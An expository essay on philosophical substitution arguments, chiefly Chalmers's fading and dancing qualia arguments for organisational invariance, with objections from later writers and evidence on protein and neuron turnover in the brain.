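# Replacing parts of the brain: which substitutions would preserve conscious experience, and on what principle?

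## What is a substitution argument?

In a substitution argument, a philosopher imagines replacing some parts of a conscious system, nearly always a human brain, with different parts. The philosopher holds one thing fixed, usually what the parts do, and draws a conclusion about whether consciousness would survive. Philosophers have used such arguments since about 1980 to debate whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts work together.

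In the simplest case, a surgeon replaces a single neuron in the brain of a healthy, awake woman with a tiny device. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) describes the device as a silicon chip with transducers, which convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and the result is converted back into electrical and chemical form. The neighbouring cells receive what the neuron would have sent them, so they fire as they would have fired, and so do the cells beyond them, all the way to the muscles of the woman's mouth and hands. If a friend asks how she feels, she gives the same answer she would have given without the surgery.

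Suppose the swap did change what she feels. One explanation is that the device was never a full replacement, because the neuron did more for its neighbours than the designers knew. Someone who gives this explanation is disputing the description of the swap. Another explanation is that the device does everything the neuron did for its neighbours, but experience depends on something besides the signals the neuron sent, such as the chemicals inside it, the fact that it was alive, or the physical process that produced the signals. Someone who gives this explanation has to say what experience depends on. If they are right, the woman would also never mention the change, because everything that moves her mouth would go on as before.

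### The terms

*Experience*, or phenomenal consciousness, means what it is like for a subject to see, hear or feel something. A smoke detector and a cook both respond to burning toast, but presumably only the cook smells anything. Philosophers call the particular qualities of experience, such as that smell or the red of a tomato, *qualia*.

*Functional organisation* is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers specifies a functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules of dependence. These rules determine each component's next state from the inputs and the earlier states of all the components, and the system's outputs from the component states. The description includes nothing else about the components. A coin-operated turnstile is a simple example. It has one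 component with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it. Pushing the unlocked bar lets one person through and locks it again, while pushing the locked bar does nothing. Either a steel ratchet or an electromagnet could satisfy this description.

Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share a functional organisation and are in corresponding states at the same time. Chalmers adds the second condition because his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organisation but would not share his experiences.

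A *role* is a causal job, and a *realizer* is the physical mechanism that does it. Getting corks out of bottles is a role. A waiter's single-handled corkscrew and the double-handled kind do that job by different mechanisms, so they are different realizers. A *substrate* is the physical material or mechanism that carries an organisation. Pober and Schwitzgebel discuss the corkscrews in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* and also give examples of substrates. A cup may be glass or ceramic, and a hard drive may be solid state, optical or magnetic. Not every material works, since nobody can make a cup out of air. Consciousness presumably also allows some variation in substrate, since a chimpanzee's brain is a slightly different substrate from a human one and works well. People disagree about how much the substrate can vary and in which respects.

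*Grain* is the level of detail used to compare the parts, states and timing of two systems. "Corkscrew" describes many more objects than "corkscrew of moulded plastic in exactly this shape". Chalmers notes that, at a very coarse grain, the brain's two hemispheres probably form a simple two-component organisation, which many things other than brains could share. He therefore asks for a grain fine enough to determine everything the whole system is disposed to do, and he thinks a description at the level of neurons is likely to be enough.

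Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that "the same organisation" has a definite meaning once the material changes. On his view, a process that takes one millisecond longer is a slightly different process, so functional similarity comes in degrees and the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in other hardware is confused. But a word processor runs faster on one computer than on another, and few people would say that it is a different program. One of the main disputes about neural replacement is whether such differences matter as little in brains.

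Something is *nomologically possible* if the actual laws of nature allow it. A car that outruns light involves no contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it. A road bridge from Ireland to Canada is nomologically possible, even though nobody will build one. Substitution arguments, as Chalmers and most later writers use them, concern what the laws allow. Chalmers grants that a functional isomorph without experience is intelligible, and perhaps logically possible. His question is whether one could exist in the actual world. He thinks its intelligibility is no more evidence that it could than the intelligibility of a universe without relativity is evidence against Einstein's theory. His conclusion is therefore open both to people who think experience is physical and to some who think it is something over and above the physical.

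The substitution only has to be possible under the laws of nature, so the objection that no surgeon could ever do it does not count for much. A technical obstacle need not reflect any law. A much more serious objection is that the laws of nature do not allow a silicon part that does all this, and Pober and Schwitzgebel think this objection is correct.

### How the thought experiment developed

The thought experiment came out of a debate about intentionality, the capacity of thoughts and words to be about things. John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no program is by itself sufficient for thinking, and that a thinking machine would need internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain.

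One of the commentaries printed alongside the paper, Zenon Pylyshyn's *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980), contains what Godfrey-Smith thinks may be the first neural replacement argument. Pylyshyn imagined integrated circuit chips gradually replacing a person's brain cells, with each chip keeping the input-output function of the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, the person would probably keep talking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by the words. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and offered it as a reason to reject Searle's view. He also asked Searle to specify which kind of stuff matters, whether assemblies of cells, single neurons, protoplasm, protein molecules, or atoms of carbon and hydrogen. He thought that whichever level Searle chose, somebody could simulate it in the wrong stuff.

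Searle replied in the same issue, in 1980, that he had no proof that a system of chips could not have intentionality, and that it was an empirical question whether silicon could stand in for the electrochemical workings of a damaged brain. But he denied that running the right program would guarantee intentionality. He also said that he could have made his whole argument about pains and tickles, which is roughly the direction the debate then took.

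Another commentator, John Haugeland, proposed a different kind of substitution, in which a thin coating stops a Chinese speaker's neurons from firing and a demon compensates by stimulating the neurons as if they had fired. Searle accepted that the speaker would still understand Chinese, reasoning that her neurons keep their causal powers and only need some help. In a short 1982 comment, Steven Savitt connected the demon with the "brain simulator" reply to Searle, the suggestion that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker. Chalmers counts Savitt's discussion among the early replacement scenarios. The demon is useful because it takes over only one part of what a neuron does, so anyone who thinks neurons are special has to say which part makes them so.

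Tom Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985) describes a patient, Fred, whose neurons are gradually replaced by homunculi, tiny people who each take over the job of one neuron. Fred goes about his ordinary business between operations. After about a trillion operations, none of the original matter of his brain remains. Each homunculus calls out the state its neuron would have been in, which it tracks by listening to the others. Most have no neurons left to interact with, but the rest also read and adjust the nerve cells that carry signals into and out of Fred's "brain".

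Cuda was arguing against people who, like Searle, take the mind to be physical but reject functionalism, the view that mental states are a matter of functional role. Later summaries, such as Pober and Schwitzgebel's, tend to describe the argument as using silicon chips, but the original homunculi are a tougher test. A reader might half-consciously liken a chip to a neuron because both are small and electrical, but wouldn't do so with a crowd of people shouting to each other.

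Searle returned to the subject in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), this time writing about consciousness and telling the story from the patient's side. In one of several outcomes he considered, the patient's field of experience shrinks as the silicon goes in, while her behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object, she wants to shout that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say, out of her control, that she sees something red. In another outcome, the replacement slowly paralyses her. Searle's new idea was that experience and behaviour might diverge in a way that the patient knows about but cannot report. Chalmers objects that the patient could not form these new thoughts of horror if her brain's organisation had not changed. He also argues that the paralysis is irrelevant, because a paralysed patient's brain no longer has the organisation that the argument holds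 fixed.

Chalmers's own versions, in the 1995 paper and at greater length in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), are now the most widely discussed. He stated the general principle at stake, *organisational invariance*, according to which functional isomorphs, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. He limited the claim to nomological possibility. He also built two arguments to explain why a result is absurd, where earlier writers had mostly invited the reader to find it so. One is about experience that fades over a series of replacements, and the other is about experience that changes back and forth as a switch is flipped. The book also addresses the worry that an artificial part might only approximate a neuron. Chalmers does not claim to have a proof. He says that an opponent can still reject the conclusion, though doing so may commit her to more than she expected.

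### Presence, kind and personal survival

It is easy to confuse three questions about replacing a brain: whether the later system would have any experience at all, whether its experience would be the same in kind as the original's, and whether it would be the same person.

Some people object that a silicon isomorph would feel nothing, often because they think consciousness needs the right biochemistry. This is the *absent qualia* objection. In the *inverted qualia* objection, the isomorph is conscious and sorts tomatoes from blueberries as well as anyone, but it has the experience with tomatoes that other people have with blueberries. An argument against absent qualia may not rule out inverted qualia, since it can give a reason to think that the silicon brain feels something without giving a reason to think that it feels the same thing. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument that the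 experiences are the same in kind.

The dispute over replacing neurons with chips is about whether experience is present and what it is like. Whether the person survives is a separate question, though anyone offered a new brain would care a great deal about it. A woman in dreamless sleep has no experience but is still the same person. If an exact duplicate of her were assembled in the next room while she watched on a screen, it might have experiences just like hers, but she would have no reason to think that she had become the duplicate.

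The argument with the switch depends on the person's survival, because it needs a single person who has one experience before the change and another after it, and who could be expected to notice the difference. If half of the brain were switched at once, someone could reasonably reply that a new person had come into being, who would not be expected to notice a change. Chalmers therefore considers switching only about a tenth of the brain, and thinks that a fifth or a quarter might still be small enough to avoid this objection.

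Whether a substitution would preserve a person's conscious experience is a separate question from which things in the universe could be conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel think that the neural replacement argument fails, and also that conscious beings with a chemistry very unlike ours probably exist somewhere. These views are compatible because, even if chips could not keep a human being's experience going, something built quite differently might still have experience of its own.

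### The central problem

Some replacements plainly preserve experience. A living brain renews its atoms and molecules throughout life, and nobody thinks a person's sight flickers when one water molecule in the visual cortex replaces another. Anyone who holds that silicon parts would end or alter experience therefore has to explain the difference between the two kinds of replacement. The explanation has to name a property that the harmless replacements preserve and the harmful ones destroy, and give a reason, independent of the wish to exclude silicon, for thinking that experience depends on it. That one swap is familiar and the other strange is not enough. A boundary that meets this standard is a *principled line*. Chalmers holds that the only place to draw one is at functional organisation. Other candidates are the biochemistry of neurons, life, and the physical causal structure of the brain.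 Pylyshyn's demand that Searle name the level applies to all of these proposals, including Chalmers's, since Chalmers also has to specify how fine "a fine enough grain" is.

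## How does gradual replacement become an argument that function is enough?

Pylyshyn and Cuda offered no further argument to a reader who saw nothing absurd in a mind disappearing as chips or homunculi replaced brain cells. Chalmers describes this as a stand-off between intuitions. Many people find it bizarre that a large population organised like a brain could be conscious, but it is about as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons could be, and they are. He concludes that intuition is a poor guide to which systems the laws of nature make conscious.

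To get past the stand-off, Chalmers supposes that his opponent is right and works out what else would then have to be true. This resembles a mathematical proof by contradiction, but he aims only for a consequence that is harder to believe than organisational invariance. He has two arguments of this kind. The Fading Qualia Argument is about whether a functional isomorph would have any experience, and the Dancing Qualia Argument is mainly about whether it would have the same experience.

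### The fading argument

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, among shouting fans and bright uniforms, perhaps with a throbbing headache. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the man at the game Dave, which helps to keep him apart from the philosopher telling the story. Dave's silicon isomorph is called Robot. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

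1. Suppose the laws of nature allow Robot to exist and to have no experience at all.
2. Then they also allow a series of systems running from Dave to Robot. Each system has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the system before it, and all of them share Dave's functional organisation.
3. Dave has vivid experience and Robot has none, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades over many.
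4. It is very implausible that experience vanishes at a single replacement.
5. It is very implausible that experience fades while functional organisation stays the same.
6. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

The series in premise 2 begins with the single chip described earlier, which needs transducers on every side because all its neighbours are cells. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, an ordinary digital connection can link the two chips, so they no longer need to exchange chemicals through transducers. As the replaced region grows, more of its inner connections become digital, and biochemistry plays a part only at the edges. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, contribute to the processing, the surgeon replaces them as well. By the end, transducers remain only where the system meets the body. Someone might accept the first chip because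 it still sends its neighbours the right chemicals, but this can't explain Robot's experience, since Robot's chips send each other no chemicals.

Chalmers has several reasons for premise 4. If experience vanished at one replacement, a surgeon could turn a whole field of experience off and on by swapping one neuron for its chip and back again. The laws of nature would contain a brute discontinuity unlike any that physicists have found, and any point for the break, whether 25 or 50 per cent silicon, would be arbitrary. Chalmers argues that even in physical systems where a tiny change has an enormous effect, the effect varies continuously with the cause. Some intermediate change would therefore produce an intermediate amount of experience, which means experience would fade rather than vanish suddenly.

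In *Mind Uploading*, first published in 2010, Chalmers (2014) adds another step. Suppose that replacing one component ends experience. The surgeon can instead replace its ten or more subcomponents one at a time. Either experience fades over those replacements, or it vanishes at one of them, in which case the surgeon can divide that subcomponent too. Eventually the opponent has to accept fading or say that one neuron, or something even smaller, makes the difference between a rich conscious state and none.

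The image of experience blinking on and off is probably the weakest part of this argument. Mogensen notes that ordinary experience may itself come in discrete frames with gaps between them, a hypothesis with some empirical support. People would not notice the gaps because they would have no experience during them. But that possibility doesn't affect the point about discontinuous laws.

The argument for premise 5 concerns Joe, a system about halfway along the series. Where Dave sees bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe might see tepid pink and murky brown. Shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe, who hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a very mild twinge. Yet Joe has Dave's functional organisation, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms, discriminates the shades as well as Dave does, and may complain about the noise. If making a judgement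 depends only on how a mind functions, he also wrongly judges that his experience is vivid, and he could not correct this by reflecting.

Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a conscious, rational being could be this wrong about its own experience. When people fall asleep, their experience fades, but so does their functioning, and they do not normally believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Some blind patients insist they can see, but their capacity to form beliefs is impaired in a way that Joe's is not. Searle's silently horrified patient would avoid Joe's mistake. But Joe's remaining neurons are doing what they did in Dave's brain, so the horror would have to come from the chips, and Chalmers thinks Searle could hardly mean that.

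Chalmers allows, for the sake of argument, that experience might fade gradually to nothing as neurons are replaced, and objects to what experience would have to be like partway through. His argument resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't rely on the same reasoning. That reasoning would conclude that Robot must be conscious because one neuron can never make the difference between consciousness and its absence.

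In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers also imagines a society in which many people have partly silicon brains. If replacement makes experience fade, some of these people have badly degraded experience while insisting that nothing has changed. Chalmers expects that few people would seriously believe this of their own friends and family. He may well be right, but this is a prediction about what people would believe, and the friends would behave the same way whether or not their experience had faded.

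### The dancing argument

Even if the fading argument works, Robot might see blue where Dave sees red. The systems between them could see colours between red and blue without being badly mistaken about their experience the way Joe would be. They would be right when they said that their experience was intense or that two shades looked different, so the dancing argument relies on a different mistake.

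Suppose Dave sees red when he looks at an apple and his silicon isomorph sees blue. The systems in the series that are 10 per cent silicon, 20 per cent silicon, and so on divide the change from Dave to the isomorph into ten steps. Red and blue are too different for every step to be so small that one person having the experiences on either side of it could not tell them apart. So at least one step must involve a noticeable difference, even though the systems it connects differ in only a tenth of their parts.

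For simplicity, suppose this step is the one from Dave to a system called Bill, and that Bill sees blue. The difference between their experiences could be smaller, as long as it was noticeable. Surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Dave's head as a backup for the neural circuit that does the same job. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states, but a switch controls which one affects the rest of the brain.

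Before the switch is flipped, Dave presumably still sees red, because the backup circuit has no effect on anything. After the flip, Dave's brain uses the silicon circuit, and he is the same as Bill except for some idle neurons. Bill sees blue, so Dave does too. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the apple look red, then blue, then red again to Dave, so that the colours, as Chalmers puts it, "dance" before his eyes.

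But Dave does not notice. To notice, he would have to be startled, or pause, or think that something was odd, but his functional organisation changes exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. Even if he were staring at the apple and waiting for the colour to change, he would report a steady red. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that a rational, attentive person would notice such a change, so he rejects the supposition that led to it. The same reasoning works against absent qualia, with Dave's experience switching between vivid and tepid instead of between red and blue.

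Chalmers adds that if such changes in experience could go unnoticed, they might already be happening to everyone, since molecular details in the brain change all the time without affecting what its parts do.

He also suggests that somebody could in principle carry out the experiment, but that it would be pointless because the subject would certainly report a constant red. He thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. That seems too generous, because the subject would say the same thing if the colours were dancing, so the report cannot help us decide whether they are.

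The choice of a tenth is a compromise between larger steps, which bring back the worry that the flip creates a new person, and smaller steps, which let more inversions go undetected. Between a dark red and a slightly darker red there may be nine intermediate shades, with no noticeable difference between neighbours. If Dave saw the first red and his isomorph saw the second, no flip of a tenth would produce a noticeable change. With steps of a quarter, only inversions made up of four unnoticeable changes could go undetected. Chalmers's better answer is that colour experience probably depends on a small area of the visual cortex. Surgeons could then put that whole area on the switch while leaving nearly all of the brain alone, so even a mild inversion would happen all at once.

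van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*, think the argument fails even when the switch controls only the visual cortex. They distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. Before the flip, one physical system sees red. After it, a slightly different system sees blue. It does not follow that either system experiences a change, and they argue that neither would. Remembering how an apple looked probably uses some of the same visual mechanisms as looking at one. With the silicon cortex running, then, Dave sees a blue apple and also remembers it as blue. He compares the two, finds no difference and says so.

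This is a good objection to using the argument to rule out inverted qualia. It doesn't depend on whether Dave is still the same person, a question van Heuveln and colleagues advise leaving alone. It implies that his memory of how the apple looked a moment ago is false, but that is a much smaller error than Joe's. The objection is less helpful to someone who thinks the silicon cortex would make Dave's experience fade. In that case Dave would be wrong about what he was experiencing now, and a matching change in his memories would not make him right.

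### The loopholes Chalmers admits

One gap in the dancing qualia argument is that it doesn't rule out slight inversions. Chalmers says he could accept them because the differences would be too small to be interesting, but he thinks it would be odd if the world allowed tiny inversions and no larger ones.

Another gap concerns speed. If a silicon system runs much faster or slower than Dave's brain, surgeons cannot expect one of its circuits to work normally in his head. They could use a version adjusted to his speed, so the argument leaves open only that a change of speed might itself alter experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do this when nothing else could.

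Flipping the switch also cannot test whether experience depends directly on history. Perhaps a man born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. Flipping the switch does not change where Dave was born, although the systems in the fading argument can have different histories. History obviously affects experience by leaving traces in the brain, but Chalmers finds it hard to believe that the distant past could affect present experience without leaving any trace, as this hypothesis requires.

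Finally, a colour at the edge of Dave's visual field might change without his noticing, because he is not attending to it. Someone could hold that functional organisation fixes the colours he attends to and something else fixes the rest. Presumably a patch that looked green at the edge would then have to turn red whenever he attended to it.

### A law of nature

Chalmers takes the arguments to support organisational invariance as a law of nature, but gives two reasons why they cannot make it a conceptual truth. First, fading and dancing qualia seem to be coherent ideas, however unlikely. Second, even if those ideas were contradictory, the arguments would establish only that *if* one system with a certain organisation has an experience, every system with that organisation has it. People know from their own case that at least one such system has experience, but no analysis of concepts guarantees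 it.

Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. It holds that functional organisation is enough for experience, given the laws of nature, but that experience need not *be* functional organisation. Physicalists can accept this principle, and so can dualists, who can treat it as a basic law connecting physical facts with a further kind of fact. Chalmers himself rejects physicalism, and Brown's *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness* presents the principle, organisational invariance, as one of the fundamental laws that Chalmers hopes a science of consciousness will contain.

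However, panpsychism, a view that attracts Chalmers, may fit badly with the principle. Panpsychists think that mind, or something that gives rise to it, is a basic feature of all matter. On the version at issue, physics describes only what particles do, and experience also depends on what they are like in themselves. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* describes a world with two kinds of particle that behave identically, only one of which gives rise to experience. A woman there has a terrible headache, and a switch connects her brain either to the circuit responsible for it or to a copy made of the other particles. As the switch is flipped back and forth, her pain comes and goes without her noticing.

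Finding this incredible is a reason to doubt panpsychism. But people who accept panpsychism can't tell that our own world isn't like hers, so they lose the reason for believing that experience never fades or dances. The paper allows that the two views could both be true, but whether the two arguments are persuasive seems to depend partly on what one already believes about matter.

### Which argument is stronger?

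In 1995 Chalmers thought that dancing qualia were an order of magnitude harder to accept than fading qualia, because the subject would fail to notice a sudden and striking change. But Mogensen, citing Chalmers's 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness*, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* quotes the same book, where Chalmers calls the dancing argument "something less than a reductio". The paper attributes his change of view to research on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene.

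It also reports a reason Chalmers gave in a conference discussion. Dancing qualia require only momentary errors, which the massive switching in the brain at that moment might explain, whereas fading qualia require huge, ongoing errors.

The reversal affects the conclusion as well as the order of the arguments. The fading argument is about whether experience is present. Chalmers still relies on the dancing argument to argue that an isomorph's experience is also the same in kind, and in *Mind Uploading* he uses it only for that. So even someone who likes both arguments should be more confident that Robot feels something than that Robot sees red.

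### Where an opponent can disagree

An opponent who thinks that silicon would end or alter experience has to reject at least one of these claims:

- *The series of isomorphs is possible.* Perhaps no chip can do exactly what a neuron does. Chalmers replies that organisational invariance would still be true of whatever isomorphs there are. That is correct, but the principle would then tell us nothing about silicon brains.
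- *Experience must either vanish at one replacement or fade.* Mogensen rejects this by arguing that it could be indeterminate whether a system in the middle has Dave's full, vivid experience, while it is quite definite that the system has no fainter one.
- *Experience would not vanish at one replacement.* An opponent can accept a sharp break in the laws of nature, wherever it falls.
- *A system's functional organisation fixes what it believes about its experience.* Searle's story of the silently horrified patient is incompatible with this.
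- *A rational being with nothing wrong with it could not be as mistaken as Joe.* Mogensen reports an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks that there *is* something wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring. Chalmers says that Joe is working properly because he functions just as Dave does, but whether functioning is all that matters is the very thing in dispute. Mogensen thinks this part of the argument needs a firmer basis, though he would not be surprised if somebody found one.
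- *Dave would notice if his colours danced.* An opponent can say that introspection is less reliable than this, or agree with van Heuveln and colleagues that nobody in the story is in a position to compare the two colours.

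## Why does anyone who rejects a replacement need a principle?

Living brains renew their own parts, so someone who thinks a silicon chip would end or alter experience has to object to something about the chip, not to replacement itself. How hard that is depends partly on which of its parts a brain replaces.

### What a living brain replaces

Most proteins in the brain last for days. Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (*Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, 2018) fed mice a diet in which the amino acid lysine contained a heavier form of carbon, then tracked how quickly the heavy lysine appeared in about 3,500 brain proteins. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, most proteins had a half-life (the time it takes for half the copies to disappear) of 3 to 13 days, although the full range was about one day to several hundred.

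Many of the receptors that detect glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to excite one another, have a lifetime of nine or ten days. After a hundred days only about one in a thousand of the original copies remains, and the cell goes on detecting glutamate with new ones. The new copies contain some old matter, because only about half of their lysine, an amino acid, comes straight from food and the rest comes from proteins that the body has broken down.

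Nobody can repeat this experiment on living people. *Proteome Dynamics in iPSC-Derived Human Dopaminergic Neurons* gives a median protein half-life of 97 hours in human neurons grown in a dish. Proteins turn over faster in a dish than in an animal, so their half-life in a human brain is probably longer.

A few proteins last much longer than this. *The maintenance of oocytes in the mammalian ovary involves extreme protein longevity* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of brain proteins have half-lives above 100 days. In *Identification of Long-Lived Proteins Reveals Exceptional Stability of Essential Cellular Structures*, Toyama, Savas and colleagues (2013) looked for such proteins by raising rats on food containing a heavy form of nitrogen until six weeks after birth. They then switched the rats to ordinary food and checked which brain proteins still contained the heavy nitrogen up to a year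 later. About a quarter of one group of proteins in the nuclear pores, the channels into and out of a cell's nucleus, had not been renewed after a year. Histone H3.1, a protein that DNA winds around, was even more stable, with up to 85 per cent of it still original. *The nuclear envelope and nuclear pore complexes in neurodegenerative diseases* also describes some pore proteins as lasting for years.

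Cells install H3.1 only when they divide, so its survival is also evidence that rats hardly renew their neurons. Humans hardly renew most of theirs either. Nuclear weapons tests during the Cold War greatly increased the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and it has been falling since. A cell's DNA keeps the concentration from when the cell formed, so biologists can estimate the cell's age. *Neocortical neurogenesis in humans is restricted to development* (Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues, 2006) applied this method to the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans* (Ernst and Frisén, 2015) summarizes the results, which show that cortical neurons are as old as the person, even after a stroke.

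There are some exceptions. Ernst and Frisén report that people form new neurons throughout life in the striatum, which helps control movement, and in part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. But the evidence on the hippocampus conflicts. *Understanding the Real State of Human Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis* cites an estimate of 700 new neurons a day and a later study that detected none in adults. The brain's other cells renew themselves more readily. The olfactory bulb, which processes smells, adds between 2 and 3.4 per cent of its non-neuronal cells each year but only 0.008 per cent of its neurons, according to figures in *Sexual Dimorphism in the Human Olfactory Bulb*.

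The popular idea that the body replaces all its cells every few years is wrong about the cortex. Ordinary turnover is a precedent for exchanging molecules inside a cell that stays where it is, but not for removing a cortical neuron, as an opponent of silicon parts can fairly point out. But the lack of a precedent doesn't explain what would go wrong. If a surgeon swapped a cortical neuron for an exact living copy, connected in the same way, it is hard to see why experience would suffer, even though this replacement doesn't happen naturally in the cortex.

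### Could our own experience be changing now?

Chalmers suggests that evolution keeps the functions of the brain's parts fairly steady because an animal depends on them, but that there is no similar pressure to keep the positions and atomic makeup of the molecules steady. So he thinks that if experience depends on such details, everyone's colour experiences might already be switching back and forth without anyone noticing.

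Hardly anybody believes their own experience is switching back and forth without their noticing. Chalmers thinks we dismiss this possibility because we assume people can notice significant changes in their experience. Someone who says Dave's colours could switch back and forth without his noticing has given up that assumption, so she can't use it to dismiss the same suspicion about herself. Chalmers also sees no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter if changes within neurons do not. He concludes that "the only place to draw a principled line is at the functional level".

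Of the two challenges here, the one about principle is easier to answer. Someone who rejects a replacement need not think that every physical detail matters. Suppose she thinks that experience depends on the flow of sodium and potassium ions through protein channels. A neuron replaces its channels, but it builds the new ones from the same genes, and the ions are still sodium and potassium. Natural selection tends to keep this chemistry stable because the cell needs it to function. So on her view, ordinary turnover doesn't affect experience. Chalmers moves too quickly from the claim that *some* details of realization matter to the worry that the details now changing in our heads might be among them.

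However, she can give this answer only because she has said what matters. Someone who says only that silicon is too different from neurons can't explain why other differences are small enough not to matter. Brains vary chemically over a lifetime. Toyama and colleagues found that in old rats, three of the long-lasting pore proteins had fallen to less than 85 per cent of their level in young ones. Almost nobody would take this as evidence about the rats' experience, but someone who hasn't specified which differences matter can't say why not.

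The challenge about scepticism is harder to answer. Even if the opponent names a property, her confidence that her own experience is steady now rests on her theory rather than on her having noticed no change. She could reply that people are good at noticing changes as long as their brains are made of the right material. This isn't absurd, since people trust bathroom scales on a hard floor even though the scales are often inaccurate on carpet. But we can explain how carpet affects the scales. The opponent would need a similar explanation of why introspection stops working once silicon is involved, even though it produces all the same judgements as before.

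She also needs a reason for thinking that ordinary turnover is harmless. The fact that nobody has complained about it isn't enough, because Dave wouldn't complain about his chips either. A better reason is that a fresh copy of a protein has every property of the old one that anyone could think relevant to experience, and differs only in which atoms it contains and where they have been. This reason doesn't extend to silicon, so she can accept it and still reject the chips, but she still has to say which of the many differences between a protein and a chip is the important one.

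### Eight replacements

The following series of replacements lets us compare proposals about where to draw the line by applying them all to the same cases. It isn't a plan for surgery, and the order doesn't imply that each replacement is riskier than the one before.

1. *An atom for another atom of the same element.* This happens all the time. The experimenters who fed animals heavy carbon and heavy nitrogen were causing slightly unusual replacements of this kind.
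2. *A protein for a fresh copy.* A receptor wears out and the cell puts an identical one in its place.
3. *A protein for a different molecule with the same local effect.* A synthetic channel, say, lets the same ions through at the same moments, but it is not a protein at all.
4. *A chemical synapse for an electronic link.* At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that another detects. The link registers that the first neuron has fired and acts on the second directly, so no substance crosses the gap. Both neurons stay alive.
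5. *A neuron for a chip.* This is Chalmers's first case, in which the chip still gives its neighbours the chemicals they would have received.
6. *A brain region for a circuit that keeps only its boundary signals.* The rest of the brain receives exactly what the region would have sent, but nothing inside the circuit need correspond to the region's individual neurons.
7. *The whole brain for hardware with the same neuron-level organisation.* Every neuron has a physical counterpart that interacts with the others as the neuron did. Robot is a system of this kind.
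8. *The whole brain for a program on a conventional computer.* The computer stores a description of each neuron and updates the descriptions in turn, using the same processor for a great many of them.

In replacements 3 to 8, the new part must work well enough that the person goes on behaving as she would have done. Whether anything other than a neuron could do this is a separate dispute. To compare lines, we assume that each replacement is possible.

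The series doesn't run smoothly from more brain-like to less. Replacing one region with a circuit (6) keeps most of the original brain, while replacing the whole brain with neuron-like hardware (7) keeps none of it. Yet organisational invariance, applied at the level of neurons, implies that experience would survive in case 7. It doesn't settle case 6, because the circuit may be organised completely differently inside from the region it replaces. Someone who thinks living cells matter would probably worry more about case 7.

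The list also shows that "silicon" covers several different changes. An electronic link (4) removes a chemical signal but no cell, while replacing a neuron with a chip (5) removes a cell but keeps the chemical signals to its neighbours. If the opponent accepts one of these and rejects the other, she has already told us something about what she thinks experience depends on.

### What makes a line principled?

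A principled line has to meet four conditions.

The principle has to name the relevant property without mentioning consciousness. Searle's original demand, that a thinking machine have causal powers equivalent to a brain's, does not do this as it stands. It identifies those powers only as whatever brains use to produce a mind, so nobody can check whether a chip has them.

The line must also leave ordinary turnover on the harmless side. That excludes a rule that experience depends on a brain's original atoms, since most of its proteins are replaced within weeks. A rule that experience depends on the neurons a person was born with would still be possible, at least in the cortex, as would a rule about her original DNA.

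The next condition is independent support, which those rules lack. Nothing we know suggests that a neuron's age matters to what anyone sees or feels. A rule based on some property of neurons would have some initial support if drugs that altered the property also altered people's experience, or if there were an argument that the property explains some feature of experience, such as the way sights and sounds belong to a single scene.

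This support is hard to get, for a reason Saad (2024) explains in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that people have visual experiences exactly when certain neurons are in a certain state. Those neurons might also play a certain functional role whenever they are in that state, and then the role would match the experiences just as well. In a living brain, a functional role and the physical state that realizes it nearly always occur together, so a correlation between neurons and experience doesn't show which of the two is responsible. Similarly, if a drug blocks a receptor and dulls experience but also changes which neurons fire, the result isn't good evidence for either biochemistry or function over the other.

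Finally, nobody should draw the line merely to exclude one case. A rule against silicon would exclude Chalmers's chips but allow chips made of gallium arsenide, another semiconductor, and Cuda's homunculi, who are alive and contain no silicon. Someone who wants to exclude all of these has to say what neurons have that the others lack, and then accept the consequences if something else has it too.

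When discussing aliens, Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest a further requirement, that any division between conscious and non-conscious beings with sophisticated behaviour should match some important functional deficit in the non-conscious ones. That's a sensible starting assumption about aliens, but applying it to replacements would settle the question in advance, because a functional isomorph has no functional deficit.

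None of the four conditions requires a sharp boundary. If experience depends on a property that comes in degrees, there may be a wide range of cases in which it is hard to say what happens. But anyone who proposes a boundary has to specify whether it marks the loss of a particular experience or of all experience. Very few materials might be able to support Dave's exact experience of red, while many could support some experience or other. Someone who defends only the claim about Dave's exact experience has not yet given any reason to think that Robot feels nothing.

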